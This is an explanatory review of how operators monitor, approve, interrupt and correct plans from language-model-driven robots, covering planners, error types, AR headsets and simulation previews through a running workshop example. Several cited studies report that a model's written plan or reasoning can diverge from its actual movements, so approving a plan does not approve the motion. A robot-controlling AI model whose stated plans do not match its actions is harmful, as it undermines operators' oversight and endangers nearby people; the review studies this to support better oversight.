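# Human oversight of language-model-driven robots in shared workspaces: how operators monitor, interrupt and correct robot plans

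## How a language model controls a robot, and where a person can step in

A language-model-driven robot takes instructions in ordinary speech or text. A large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, turns the instruction into a series of actions, and the robot carries them out. This approach is most attractive for collaborative robots, which work alongside people in factories, on farms and in hospitals, because their tasks change often and the people around them are rarely programmers. These robots are usually programmed with a handheld teach pendant. According to Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *SHRIMP*, the pendant still makes the user specify joint positions and build every task step by step from scratch.

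The operator is responsible for what such a robot does, and may stand beside it or supervise it from another room. How much the operator can do depends on what the system shows them and when.

For example, an operator in a workshop tells a mobile arm (a robot arm on a wheeled base) to "clear the bench and put the solvent away". The bench holds a spanner, a drill, an open can of solvent and a bottle of coolant about the same size as the can. A steel cabinet for flammable liquids stands across the room. A colleague at a side bench is cutting a bracket with an angle grinder, which throws sparks.

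### From the instruction to the movement

If the operator speaks, speech recognition first converts the request to text. The language model also needs information about what is in the room. In SHRIMP, which Schroder and colleagues built for two robot arms at a table, a depth camera films the scene and an object detector locates each object it recognises. The planner, meaning the language model with its prompt and inputs, receives these positions along with the robot's configuration, the user's request and a list of skills. A skill is an action the robot can already perform, such as grasping or driving to a point.

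What the detector can recognise limits every later step. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had two robots collect rubbish in a mock home and restricted the detector to the names of the pieces of rubbish. That is sensible in an experiment, but a detector restricted to tools and containers would give a workshop robot's planner no information about colleagues nearby.

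The planner's output is a plan: an ordered list of skills with their parameters. A sound one for the workshop would be:

1. place the spanner in the tool tray
2. place the drill in the tool tray
3. press the lid onto the solvent can
4. drive to the cabinet and open its door
5. drive back to the bench and pick up the solvent can
6. drive to the cabinet and place the can on the lower shelf
7. close the cabinet door

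The robot takes the detour in step 4 because it has only one arm. Its gripper must be free before it can open the door. A condition like this, which must be true before a skill can run, is called a precondition.

Each line stands for several movements. SHRIMP's pick-and-place skill, for example, consists of nine smaller skills, seven that move the gripper to set positions and two that close and open it. For each position, software computes the joint angles that bring the gripper there. A controller, which runs a thousand times a second in these arms, then drives the motors. Before the arms move, SHRIMP checks that each grasp will land on the intended object and that neither arm will hit the other or the objects on the table. If a check fails, the software adjusts the plan.

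After each action, the planner needs feedback on whether it worked. In Hasegawa and colleagues' system, the planner issues one action, receives only "success" or "failure", and selects the next. A drive counts as a success once the software has found a path to the destination, but a grasp counts only if the arm can reach the position and a second model confirms from the camera image that the gripper holds the object. Even so, the robot may not detect that an object it dropped has fallen off the table, and may keep searching for it. Current models also have difficulty judging progress from video. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model, Google DeepMind's planner of July 2026, sorts video frames into five stages of task completion with 57.4% accuracy, a higher score than competing models achieved.

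### Plans an operator can read, and models without one

This design goes back to 2022, when Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, a kitchen robot with a fixed repertoire of skills. SayCan gives every skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed, given the current state)

The language model supplies the first probability. The second comes from a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to work right now. Suppose the workshop robot is holding the can in front of the closed cabinet. The language model might rate "open the door" at 0.6 and "put down the can" at 0.1. If the value function gives 0.05 for opening the door with a full gripper and 0.9 for putting the can down, the products are 0.03 and 0.09, so the robot puts the can down. Based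 on the language model's ratings alone, it would have tried to open the door while still holding the can.

SayCan writes its steps as a numbered list in plain English, but the robot executes each step before it selects the next. An operator can therefore read the next step and the scores used to select it, but can't see the whole list in advance. Hasegawa and colleagues' planner works the same way, whereas SHRIMP writes out the full plan first.

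Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the change of room barely affected planning but made execution much worse. The language model accounted for 65% of the errors. On long tasks, its errors were mostly stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. In the workshop, a robot that made this error would clear other items from the bench but leave the solvent there.

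In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write a short Python program instead. A program can include conditions and loops (move right until the camera detects an apple), and it gives a vague word like "faster" a numerical value. An operator who reads Python can inspect the whole program, but cannot tell from a loop how many times a movement will repeat. The software refused to run programs containing import statements or a few risky commands. This protects the computer but not people near the arm.

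A vision-language-action model replaces the list with a single network that takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs robot movements, usually in chunks that cover a short stretch of time. Schroder and colleagues describe such models as black boxes that make it hard for users to validate a task before the robot performs it. Users also have no obvious place to look up which object the robot has matched to "the solvent". Matching words to things is called grounding, and Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that these models have no explicit module for it.

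Leading systems of 2025 and 2026 combine the two designs. A planner sends short instructions to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner checks the weather forecast, then tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. The team measured a failure rate of 22% on long tasks. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. With a general-purpose model as the planner, planning failures alone came to 25.5%. The successor, Gemini Robotics 2, keeps the division between planner and action model, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

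Operators of these systems can see quite a lot of text. Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes "thinking traces", short statements of the next step, before it moves, and its developers say a person can use them to predict what the robot will do. Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a robot that can explain its approach while it acts. π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, works from a short text subtask such as "open the fridge door". In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) let either a person or another model supply the subtask, and add a generated image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The image is meant to steer the robot, but an operator could also look at it.

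A robot's movements may not match its written plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, show a robot whose written plan correctly names the soup while its gripper reaches for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks in simulation, their model's written plans were right every time, and most failures arose in the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. Further training often improved the driving while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the two are only loosely connected.

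In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) studied G0.5, a model that writes a plan and then its movement commands in a single stream. They altered the model's internal state so that the plan would name the other hand. Of the plans that named a hand, 88% switched sides, but none of the 35 reaching movements did. They decoded the movements offline and did not run a robot. Without this change, the arm that reached was always the one in the instruction, so G0.5's plans are not routinely false. But the plans have little effect on which arm moves, so an operator who approves a plan has not approved the movement.

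### What can go wrong in the workshop

A planning error is a fault in the plan, while an execution error is a failure that occurs as the robot carries out a sound plan. Either could occur with the instruction about the bench and the solvent.

| Error | In the workshop | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The system matches "the solvent" to the coolant bottle and puts that in the cabinet | Planning |
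| Wrong order | The plan carries the open can across the room and presses the lid on at the cabinet | Planning |
| Violated precondition | The plan picks up the can before it opens the cabinet, so the robot arrives with its only gripper full | Planning |
| Unsafe but feasible step | The plan places the can on the side bench, next to the grinder | Planning |
| Execution error | The plan is sound, but the can slips from the gripper and spills | Execution |

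Software can detect the full gripper fairly easily, because it only has to track what the robot is holding. The side bench would pass that kind of check because it is flat, within reach and has free space. Its only problem as a place for solvent is the sparks, which may be missing from the scene description.

Planning errors and execution errors are harder to tell apart with a vision-language-action model. If the model's text specifies the solvent but the gripper goes to the coolant, the fault counts as an execution error because the plan was sound. To anyone watching, though, it looks the same as a plan that specified the wrong object.

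### Five points at which a person can act

The operator first influences the robot through the instruction. Several errors start here, though none is visible yet because there is no plan. An instruction to put the solvent away does not specify which of two similar containers to move or which cabinet to use. Schroder and colleagues make the same point about "move the object left", which leaves open how far, which object, and whose left. The operator can easily remove both ambiguities in the solvent instruction by asking for the red can to go into the steel cabinet.

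The operator can next check the plan, if the system produces one before it moves. Some systems have an approval gate, which holds the robot until the operator accepts the plan. A careful reader can tell from the sequence of steps that the lid comes too late and the gripper is full. The wrong object is harder to spot, because "Pick up the solvent" reads correctly even when the system has matched the word to the coolant. The operator therefore needs to see the match itself, for instance as a marker over the bottle in an augmented-reality headset. The side bench is easy to see in the plan, but only someone who knows what the colleague is doing there would see a problem with it.

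Approving a plan before the robot moves cannot prevent execution errors. In *HAMMR*, Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo (2026) built a system that moves only after a person has approved the plan, and ran it 75 times in simulation. Eight runs failed, all because of faulty perception or motion, so checking the plan more carefully would not have prevented them. However, the planner only had to fill in ready-made templates for five simple tasks, which left little room for planning errors.

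Once the robot is at work, it may ask the operator for help, but only with problems the system detects. In the rubbish-collecting system, the planner either retries or calls for help after a failed search or grasp, so a dropped can or a door that will not open could well produce a request. Putting the coolant in the cabinet would not, because the robot completed that action without a detected failure. Parada describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that also measures whether the planner asks for human intervention when it is uncertain. Asking when uncertain would still miss cases where the system is certain but wrong.

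Operators stop the robot in response to what they can see or hear. By then, nearly every error has become a movement, such as the gripper heading for the wrong bottle or the can leaving the bench without its lid. A robot that can't open a door because its gripper is full gets stuck in front of it, which is harmless. For the other errors, the operator may have a second or two to react, or less if the can is slipping.

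Finally, the operator can correct the robot, either while it is running or after a stop. By then the operator can see the error and often its result, but the planner may have no information about either. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore have the operator fix the problem by remote control and then tell the planner in words what has changed. Correction by language also depends on whether the text influences the movement. When Palnitkar and Kurdydyk changed both G0.5's plan and its arm-selection command to specify the other side, the other arm reached in only 9% of cases. Changing the original instruction redirected the reach in 29%.

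### What a shared workspace adds

A language model's mistakes are more dangerous when it controls a robot in a shared workshop than when it writes text, which people have time to read. One reason is that a colleague working nearby did not give the instruction, has not seen the plan, and may well be wearing ear protection. That colleague relies entirely on the operator and the robot's automatic safeguards, if it has any.

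*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoid robots directed by a language model, requires the robot to slow to 30% of its top speed when a person is closer than 1.0 m and to stop when the person is closer than 0.5 m. When the robot loses its camera, the benchmark allows half a second for movement commands to stop, because messages to and from a language model in the cloud take time. A person walking at 1.4 m per second covers 0.7 m in that half second, more than the 0.5 m between the two limits. Google DeepMind's models can also stop a robot when someone comes near, but the company's safety page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates Gemini Robotics 2, warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Dedicated stop functions therefore have to work without the language model.

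Much of the possible harm is also permanent. Stopping a robot doesn't remove solvent it has already spilled, and if a spark has reached the solvent, the operator's next correction will be too late to prevent a fire.

The operator usually has other things to do. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, too many for one person to approve individually. Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo designed HAMMR for a factory in which one supervisor looks after several robots among human workers, and they want routine, low-risk actions to run without review. This demands less of the supervisor's attention, but it means the system's risk rating determines which actions a person reviews. HAMMR rates risk by the handling involved: a task without grasping is low risk, moving one object is medium, and moving several is high. The rating ignores what the object is, so moving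 a can of solvent is rated the same as moving a coffee mug.

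## Exchanging information through an augmented-reality headset

An augmented-reality (AR) headset overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. For example, it can show a marker over the bottle that the planner has matched to the phrase "the solvent". The headset's microphone and hand-tracking cameras let the operator point at things while talking to the robot.

Some headsets, such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2 and the Magic Leap 2, have transparent lenses. Others, such as the Meta Quest 3, cover the eyes and show the room as live video. Much of the research uses the HoloLens 2. Foley (2024), in *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027*, reports that Microsoft stopped making the headset in October 2024 and will supply fixes only until the end of 2027.

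### From the operator to the robot

A planner cannot act on the transcript of a spoken instruction such as "put it there", because the text does not identify the object or the place. *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) describes an early system, Put-That-There, that treated such words as temporary variables and took their values from where the user pointed.

Current headset systems do much the same. Iglesius, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *MRPoS*, built one for a small mobile robot. The wearer of a HoloLens 2 points at the floor and says something like "make an object here facing the tissue box". The software then works as follows:

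1. While the wearer speaks, the headset records the spot they are pointing at every 0.1 seconds.
2. The software groups successive spots that lie within 15 cm of the group's average, and takes the largest group as "here".
3. A language model picks the name "tissue box" out of the transcript.
4. The software looks up the stored position of the tissue box and works out which way the robot must face.
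5. A marker appears on the floor. The robot drives to it only after the wearer points at the marker and says "Go".

The language model never outputs a coordinate. When there is only one destination, a bad answer from the model can turn the marker the wrong way but cannot move it to another part of the room. The headset wearer sees the marker before the robot sets off.

Sixteen people, most of them new to headsets, tried this system, which uses speech and pointing, and an older one in which they placed markers with hand gestures alone. With the new system, they marked one destination in 5.4 seconds instead of 17.2, and three in 17.9 seconds instead of 42.9. They also rated the work as less demanding (21.7 against 35.3 on a 100-point scale), partly because they spent less time with their arms raised. Accuracy was about the same with both systems. Markers placed with speech and pointing were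 on average 8.0 cm from the target in the first task and 5.9 cm in the second. That is accurate enough to show a robot where to park, but a marker that far off could easily indicate the wrong one of two adjacent bottles.

Some systems use the direction of the wearer's gaze instead. *SemanticScanpath* (2025) combines gaze with speech so that a language model can work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to. *From Speech-to-Spatial* points out that such methods assume reliable tracking. Tracking may be unreliable in a workshop. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) used a Quest 3 to track a person's hand, but tracking suffered badly whenever something covered part of the hand, so the experiment was limited to four objects that avoided the problem. Operators who wear gloves or hold tools would probably have this problem often.

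### From the robot to the operator

The headset can show the operator the robot's plan, the path it will take, the objects its software has detected, and video from its cameras.

The plan usually appears as text or a diagram in a floating panel, content that a tablet could also show. A headset helps more with a path, because the operator sees it where the robot will move. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, drew red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 m of a four-legged robot's route. *ROS2MR* (2026) takes arm movements that students have planned in ordinary robotics software and exports them to a headset for inspection. It also describes an older experiment by Gadre and colleagues, in which 20 people programmed two pick-and-place tasks. More of them finished with a headset than with a desktop screen, and they finished sooner. But they were writing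 robot programs, which is a different task from finding a fault in a language model's plan.

The headset can mark detected objects with labels, outlines or a point cloud, a set of dots showing the surfaces the robot's sensors have measured. It can also show what the robot is about to do with an object. In the handover experiment, the wearer saw the robot's planned grasp and could shift the object before the gripper closed.

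The headset's graphics show the robot's data, which may differ from what is in the room. If the detector has labelled coolant as solvent, the headset displays the word "solvent" over the coolant. The headset draws nothing over a colleague the detector has missed, so the operator sees the same display as for a clear space. Camera video lets the operator compare a label with the picture, but it shows a missed colleague only if the camera points the right way.

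People tend to assume that a robot sees whatever they see. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested four ways of correcting this assumption with 41 participants in an assembly task. Participants judged the robot's field of view most accurately when virtual blocks on the table marked its edges, although they took longer to interpret the blocks. Giving the robot deeper virtual eye sockets also helped. A boundary like this in the workshop could show the operator that the side bench is outside the camera's view and that the planner therefore has no information about the sparks, but it could not show what the detector had missed inside the boundary.

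### How the headset and the robot share coordinates

The headset and the robot each measure positions from their own origin. To draw a marker over the coolant bottle, the software has to convert the bottle's position from the robot's coordinates to the headset's:

p(headset) = R × p(robot) + t

Here R is a rotation and t is a shift. A common way to find them is to have both devices observe the same printed marker. In *ARTOO-DARTU*, Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this once before the task began, then computed the R and t that made the two sets of measurements agree best. Iglesius and colleagues put a QR code at the origin of the robot's map, which simplifies the calculation. In the handover experiment, the team placed a virtual anchor on the robot's own origin.

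The headset must then track its position as the wearer walks around. *Augmented-Reality-Based Visualization of Navigation Data of Mobile Robots on the Microsoft Hololens* (2019) uses a printed marker first and then spatial anchors, which are places in the room that the headset can recognise again. Azure Spatial Anchors, a Microsoft cloud service, let robots and headsets recognise the same anchors. *Spatial Computing and Intuitive Interaction* (2022) reports that the service's accuracy was in the range of centimetres. Microsoft's *Azure Spatial Anchors overview* lists the service's retirement date as 20 November 2024, so anyone rebuilding a system that relied on it needs a replacement.

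*Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) reports that errors in the robot's position and the headset's position add together, and that network delay makes the mismatch worse. The headset in that experiment occasionally lost its position completely. *Technical Evaluation of HoloLens for Multimedia* (2022) found an average deviation of 0.56 cm when the wearer moved slowly and 2.63 cm when they moved fast, with a worst case of 13.38 cm during a quick turn of the head. In *What the HoloLens Maps Is Your Workspace* (2020), three quarters of the points in the headset's model of the room lay within 3.6 cm of a laser scan. A marker that the operator places on a shelf may therefore float above it or sink into it. These measurements come from older headsets, but the 6 to 8 cm errors in MRPoS, which include the wearer's own pointing error, suggest that centimetre-scale errors still matter in 2026.

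Rotation errors are easy to miss because they grow with distance. Suppose the printed marker is next to the workbench and the rotation R is wrong by one degree. Graphics at the bench look aligned, but graphics at the solvent cabinet, 4 m away, are off by 4 m × sin 1°, or about 7 cm.

An alignment error of a few centimetres can change what the operator concludes. If the can and the coolant bottle stand 8 cm apart, a marker that is 5 cm off can appear closer to the wrong one. The operator might then reject a sound plan, or approve a faulty one because the error puts the marker over the right can. If the preview shows the arm clearing the drill by 3 cm and the graphics are 5 cm off, the operator can't tell whether the arm will hit the drill. The error also affects information sent to the robot, because a virtual marker on the cabinet shelf may correspond to a point in front of the shelf in the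 robot's coordinates.

A simple check is to display a virtual copy of the robot and see whether it lines up with the real one, as *Spatial Computing and Intuitive Interaction* does. The check is worth repeating with the robot at the far end of the workspace because of the rotation problem.

### An early system with a language-model planner

*Multimodal Grounding for Embodied AI via Augmented Reality Headsets* (Wanna, Parra et al., 2023) describes a system that combines a HoloLens 2 headset with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. The robot was a wheeled Husky base with two UR5 industrial arms and a camera. Its job was to inspect places the operator chose.

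The operator created a virtual marker, dragged it to the intended location, pressed a microphone icon and spoke a command. The software combined the words and the marker's coordinates into a line of text, such as "robot go observe the valve [x=-93.6; y=11.0; yaw=-0.85]", where yaw is the direction to face. It added this line to a prompt that already contained five example commands, each with the correct output. GPT-3 returned a task graph, a plan written as linked actions. For the valve, the example graph had five steps, which were navigate, manipulate, scan, manipulate and scan. The robot's software matched each action to a skill, and the headset displayed the graph along with live video.

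The operator's marker gave the planner the location of "the valve", so the system did not need an object detector to find it in an image. This removes one common cause of wrong-object errors, but only if the operator places the marker well and the two coordinate frames agree. The operator could read the plan, but software sent the graph to the robot once GPT-3 had returned it, without waiting for approval.

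Wanna and colleagues also tested how much the output depended on the prompt. Their ten examples covered five commands, each written once with the coordinates first and once with the words first. Each prompt used two of the ten examples in a particular order, which gave 90 possible prompts. They ran each prompt on five validation cases, which took about 11 hours in total, and scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a text matches the wording of a correct answer. The best prompt averaged 0.662 and the tenth best averaged 0.524. BLEU is a poor measure of what the robot would do, because a graph with one wrong coordinate could score highly and still send the robot to the wrong place.

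The team then altered the wording of prompts. Deleting or inserting random words worsened the output only a little, but swapping words or replacing them with synonyms worsened it more. Changing "table" to "bureau", "move forward" to "approach", or digits to spelled-out numbers made the output noticeably worse.

This matters to operators because their command is part of the prompt. Someone who gets no response to "move forward to the table" will naturally rephrase it, and with this planner the new wording could produce a different plan for the same task. Newer models probably handle rewording much better. In MRPoS, a language model still identified the tissue box after speech recognition had written "Tish box", though choosing from a short list of labels is far easier than writing a plan. Even so, an operator who rephrases a command should read the whole new plan, because checking the old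 one doesn't show that the new one is correct.

Wanna and colleagues presented a demonstration and did not plant faults in the task graphs or measure whether operators noticed any. Their system often exceeded OpenAI's usage limits and then got either no reply or an incomplete graph. An incomplete graph could look like a short but reasonable plan, especially if the end was missing.

### Viewing, changing and approving a repair plan

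Parra also worked on a tool that requires the operator's approval before the robot acts. *Using Augmented Reality to Assess and Modify Mobile Manipulator Surface Repair Plans* (Regal, Swanbeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that finds corroded metal and sprays it with a protective coating. The system doesn't use a language model. Detection software finds the corrosion, and other software computes the arm's movements. The tool is still relevant because the operator can change the plan in the room itself.

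When the robot finds corrosion, a notification appears in the operator's HoloLens 2. The operator opens it to see a photograph, a point cloud over the affected surface, and the robot's planned working position, then chooses "Repair", "Modify" or "Reject". Under "Modify", the operator drags virtual boxes, cylinders or spheres over anything the robot must not spray. The robot's software removes the points inside these shapes, computes a new plan, and sends the revised point cloud back to the operator for review.

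In the demonstration, a corroded iron plate had a pipe, a valve and a pressure gauge attached to it. The operator saw the pipe in the photograph, selected "Modify" and walked over to the plate. Up close, the operator could see that the planned spraying came too near the equipment. The operator covered the equipment with a box, left a margin around it, and confirmed the revised plan. The robot then went through the spraying motion without a spray can.

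This example shows what a headset can contribute, since a text plan to "coat the corroded surface" would not have revealed the problem. But it is only one case, in which the equipment was large and obvious and the operator went to look. Regal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosen and colleagues on judging robot collisions to support their choice of a headset, and left their own user study for later. In *AR Situational Task Accept & Repair*, Regal, Swanbeck and colleagues (2024) ran pilot studies comparing the workload, usability and time of three ways of editing the point cloud. These measures show how easily people can edit a plan once they have decided it needs editing.

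In more recent projects, the supervisor oversees more robots. In a demonstration in *Coral* (2025), a wheeled robot surveys the site for corrosion, and a server authorises a four-legged robot and a large arm to spray only after a supervisor in an AR headset has reviewed the findings. The platform underlying the corrosion tool now lets several users work with up to 50 robots at once, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *AugRE* (2026). If each robot sent plans for approval, supervisors would have little time to walk up to every surface, as the operator did to find the fault in the demonstration.

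### Moving a virtual robot to control the real one

AR "puppeteer" systems are a form of teleoperation (direct remote control) in which the operator moves a virtual robot and the real one copies it. In *LLM-Driven Augmented Reality Puppeteer*, Zhang, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) showed the wearer of a Quest 3 headset a virtual copy of a robot arm, which moved in response to spoken commands such as "Blueberry, move to orange" ("Blueberry" is the wake word). Software first searched the transcript for "move to" and a colour, and passed it to a small language model only if that search failed. The team tried the system with a few acquaintances and did not evaluate it further.

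A larger study by the same group found that adding voice commands to gestures reduced performance. In *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement*, Zhang, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) gave participants five minutes to move six coloured cubes to matching squares. Each person did this once with hand gestures alone and once with a voice command for the first movement and gestures for the rest. The 40 people with valid results placed an average of 4.60 cubes with gestures alone and 3.60 when they also used voice. Some said the system did not handle their accent well. The headset displayed a message when it detected the wake word but nothing when speech recognition failed, so users could not tell a missed command from a slow one.

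However, participants found gestures more physically demanding, and some complained of fatigue. The arm also stopped about five or six times per trial, for instance because a hand had moved too fast. Even so, the result suggests that an operator who has to take over from a planner in a hurry may do better with gestures than with speech. It does not show that speech is a poor way to instruct a planner, since participants used scripted phrases and voice replaced only one short movement.

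The headset's most useful feature for supervision is that it shows both the position the operator has commanded and the position the real arm has reached, so the operator can see when the arm is lagging or stuck. However, the virtual images can clutter the operator's view. Four users of *EVE* (2024), an AR app for training robots, said that the life-size virtual arm got in the way of their work, often by hiding objects they needed to see. Users also had trouble judging depth.

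If the operator is in another room, designers can replace some or all of the real surroundings with graphics. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026) compared such views while people steered a mobile arm through several rooms to collect objects. AR, which keeps the real surroundings visible, was less mentally demanding, took less effort and caused less frustration than views made up mostly or entirely of graphics. Participants did best when they could switch between views themselves.

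Some overlays show a prediction instead of a measurement. *PLAT*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the operator's next action during remote control with a 200-millisecond delay, and displays the prediction in a HoloLens 2. The paper reports 20% shorter task times and 30% fewer errors, but not the number of participants, so the figures are weak evidence. A display like this needs to make predictions look different from sensor data, or the operator may mistake a predicted movement for one that has already happened.

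### What the graphics do to the wearer's attention

Better information about the robot can draw a person's attention away from the room. Qu and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a mock search-and-rescue task. Half wore Magic Leap 2 glasses, and half carried a phone that showed the same information on a map. The participants followed the robot as it searched a cluttered room for places that needed help. The experimenters paused the task three times, blanked the display and asked about the robot and the surroundings. Before each pause, a remote-controlled car had crossed the room, a person had walked by, or an obstacle had been hanging over the participant's path.

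People with the glasses were better at noticing the robot, but no better at understanding what it was doing, predicting what it would do next or noticing the hazards. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked at the graphics, rather than the room, in the time they no longer spent looking down at a map. An operator in the workshop could similarly follow the arrows on the floor and fail to notice that a colleague has switched on the grinder.

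The glasses can draw graphics only within a limited part of the wearer's view, so Qu and colleagues added an icon at the edge of the display that pointed towards the robot when it was out of view, as well as a small map. Both help the wearer find the robot, but the extra graphics further divide the wearer's attention.

Graphics can also block the view of real objects. Fronk and colleagues had 34 people work with a small wheeled robot in a game modelled on warehouse picking, where they had to read labels on boxes. The HoloLens 2 displayed a virtual sphere 65 cm across around the robot, containing a status panel and a thought bubble with messages such as "I'm a little tired!" when its battery was running down. Participants were 46% more efficient with this information, but only when software made the graphics transparent whenever they covered a label or a real object. With that software, participants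 were also 61% faster at the parts of the task that depended on seeing the real world.

Their separate warehouse simulation suggests that the problem grows with the number of robots. Graphics covered the label the worker needed about 0.1% of the time with two robots and up to 0.8% with ten. Even at these low rates, the hidden label in the workshop might be the one that distinguishes solvent from coolant. The transparency software also works only for things it can recognise, which in this system were text and familiar objects, so it would not work for a puddle of solvent on the floor.

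### People without a headset

The colleague at the grinder has no headset, so they see the operator looking at an empty patch of floor and pinching the air. The operator may forget that the colleague can't see the arrows showing that the robot is about to pass behind the side bench. Giving every worker a headset would solve this in principle, but visitors would still be left out, and each additional headset would have to stay aligned with the robot.

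A projector can shine the robot's route onto the floor, where everyone can see it without wearing a headset. Projection also leaves the operator's hands free, unlike AR on a phone or tablet. Its main drawback, Tornberg and colleagues note, is that it works only on surfaces. A projector can mark the area an arm will reach over, but it can't show how high the gripper will pass above the bench. People and equipment also cast shadows, which may hide the route where someone is standing.

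Designers can combine a projector with a screen. *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025) compared how usable and how demanding five interfaces were, including a projector paired with a tablet, when 20 people programmed a robot to sand a curved part of a chair. In one of the five, participants corrected the robot's model of the surface and checked its trajectory on the tablet before it started. In the workshop, the operator could similarly check the full plan on a tablet or in a headset while a projector showed the colleague where the robot would drive. The colleague would know that the robot was carrying an open can of solvent only if the projection included a warning, which the system could add only if it had identified the can correctly.

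## Checking a plan before the robot moves

An approval gate holds the robot until the operator accepts its plan, so the operator has as long as they need to look for faults. Its effectiveness depends on what the operator can see and change during that time, and on what the robot may then do without further approval.

### What the operator signs off

HAMMR, a system Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo designed for factory supervisors, works in two phases. In the planning phase, a language model matches the instruction to a type of task and fills in that task's ready-made sequence. For "pick up the red cube", the sequence is to open the gripper, approach the cube, grasp it, keep the gripper closed and move to the target. The operator reads each step with a short justification. For example, the justification for moving to 15 cm above the object is "to ensure collision-free descent".

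The operator also sees HAMMR's risk level, which depends on how many objects the robot will grasp, not on what they are. Pushing a button therefore counts as low risk, even if the button starts a machine. In the tested version, the operator would still have to approve such a plan, but HAMMR's designers intend to let low-risk actions run without review in factories.

Operators can change some of the plan's settings by typing a request such as "increase grasp offset to 0.02m". The software validates the new value and updates the plan. The language model has no access to the camera, the detector or the arm while it is planning. Without this restriction, the model could misinterpret a prompt and start the robot before anyone had approved the plan.

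Once the operator approves the plan, three programs run in a fixed order. The first collects the camera data, the second locates the objects, and the third moves the arm, which halts if a movement fails. The operator therefore approves the words "approach cube" before the software has matched them to anything in the scene. In the workshop, the operator would approve a plan to move "the solvent", and the detector could then select the coolant with no further check. The approval step would have to come after detection for the operator to see the match.

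HAMMR failed in eight of its 75 simulated trials, all in the three tasks that involved grasping. In 15 trials of each task, it failed three times to lift an object because the grasp was misaligned, three times to put rubbish in a bin because of noisy perception, and twice to stack blocks because the blocks were unstable. No faulty plan caused a failure, so checking the plans before the robot moved could not have caught any of them. The trials therefore provide no catch rate (the share of faulty plans that an operator identifies as faulty). Measuring one would require faulty plans and people to judge them.

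### Trying the plan in simulation

A written plan leaves the operator to imagine the movement. SHRIMP, the two-armed tabletop system by Schroder and colleagues, adds a simulation preview, a virtual run of the plan before the real robot moves. The user works through these steps:

1. They scan the table, and the software builds a virtual copy of the objects and arms.
2. They type an instruction, and the language model writes a plan.
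3. They read the plan as a row of high-level steps, such as "pick and place", each of which opens to show its low-level steps.
4. They run the plan in the simulator, then replay it one step at a time.
5. They rewrite the instruction, add or reorder steps, or type in new values. A red arrow in the simulation marks the position they are editing.
6. They repeat this until they are satisfied, then run the plan on the real arms.

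The software saves every version, so the user can return to an earlier one. The simulator also calculates what happens to objects when the arms push or drop them. If the gripper releases a bowl at the edge of a bin, the user can see whether the bowl lands inside or falls off the side, which a preview of only the arm's path would not show.

In the workshop, a simulation would show the robot arriving at the closed cabinet with its gripper full, and might show the can tipping off the edge of a shelf. An open can would look the same as a closed one unless the simulator modelled the liquid. SHRIMP's planner and simulator take their object positions from the same detector, so the simulation will repeat the detector's mistakes, such as a mislabelled bottle or a colleague it failed to detect.

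Schroder and colleagues tested three versions of the interface with 35 people. Each person had one kitchen task, such as setting a table, and up to ten minutes to plan it with each version. One version hid the plan, so people could only change their instruction. Another showed the high-level steps but didn't allow edits. The full version let them open, replay and edit everything.

People felt more in control with the full version than with the version that hid the plan (average rating 3.50 against 3.15) and found the system more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). Showing only the high-level steps made no significant difference to either rating. The full version was more demanding than the one that showed only high-level steps (task load 37.86 against 29.92), but this difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant called the extra features unnecessary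 for that task because the positions were already correct. The three versions did not differ significantly in usability or task success.

So people felt more in control but did not get measurably better results, even though with the full version they revised their plan an average of 6.88 times, compared with 3.68 with the hidden plan, and ran the simulation 7.61 times, compared with 4.65. One likely reason results did not improve is that all three versions included the simulation. People who could not read the plan could still watch the virtual robot put the cup in the wrong place and reword their instruction. The study therefore tests the value of seeing and editing the steps, but does not measure how much the simulation itself helps. The success score was also coarse, ranging only from 0 to 3.

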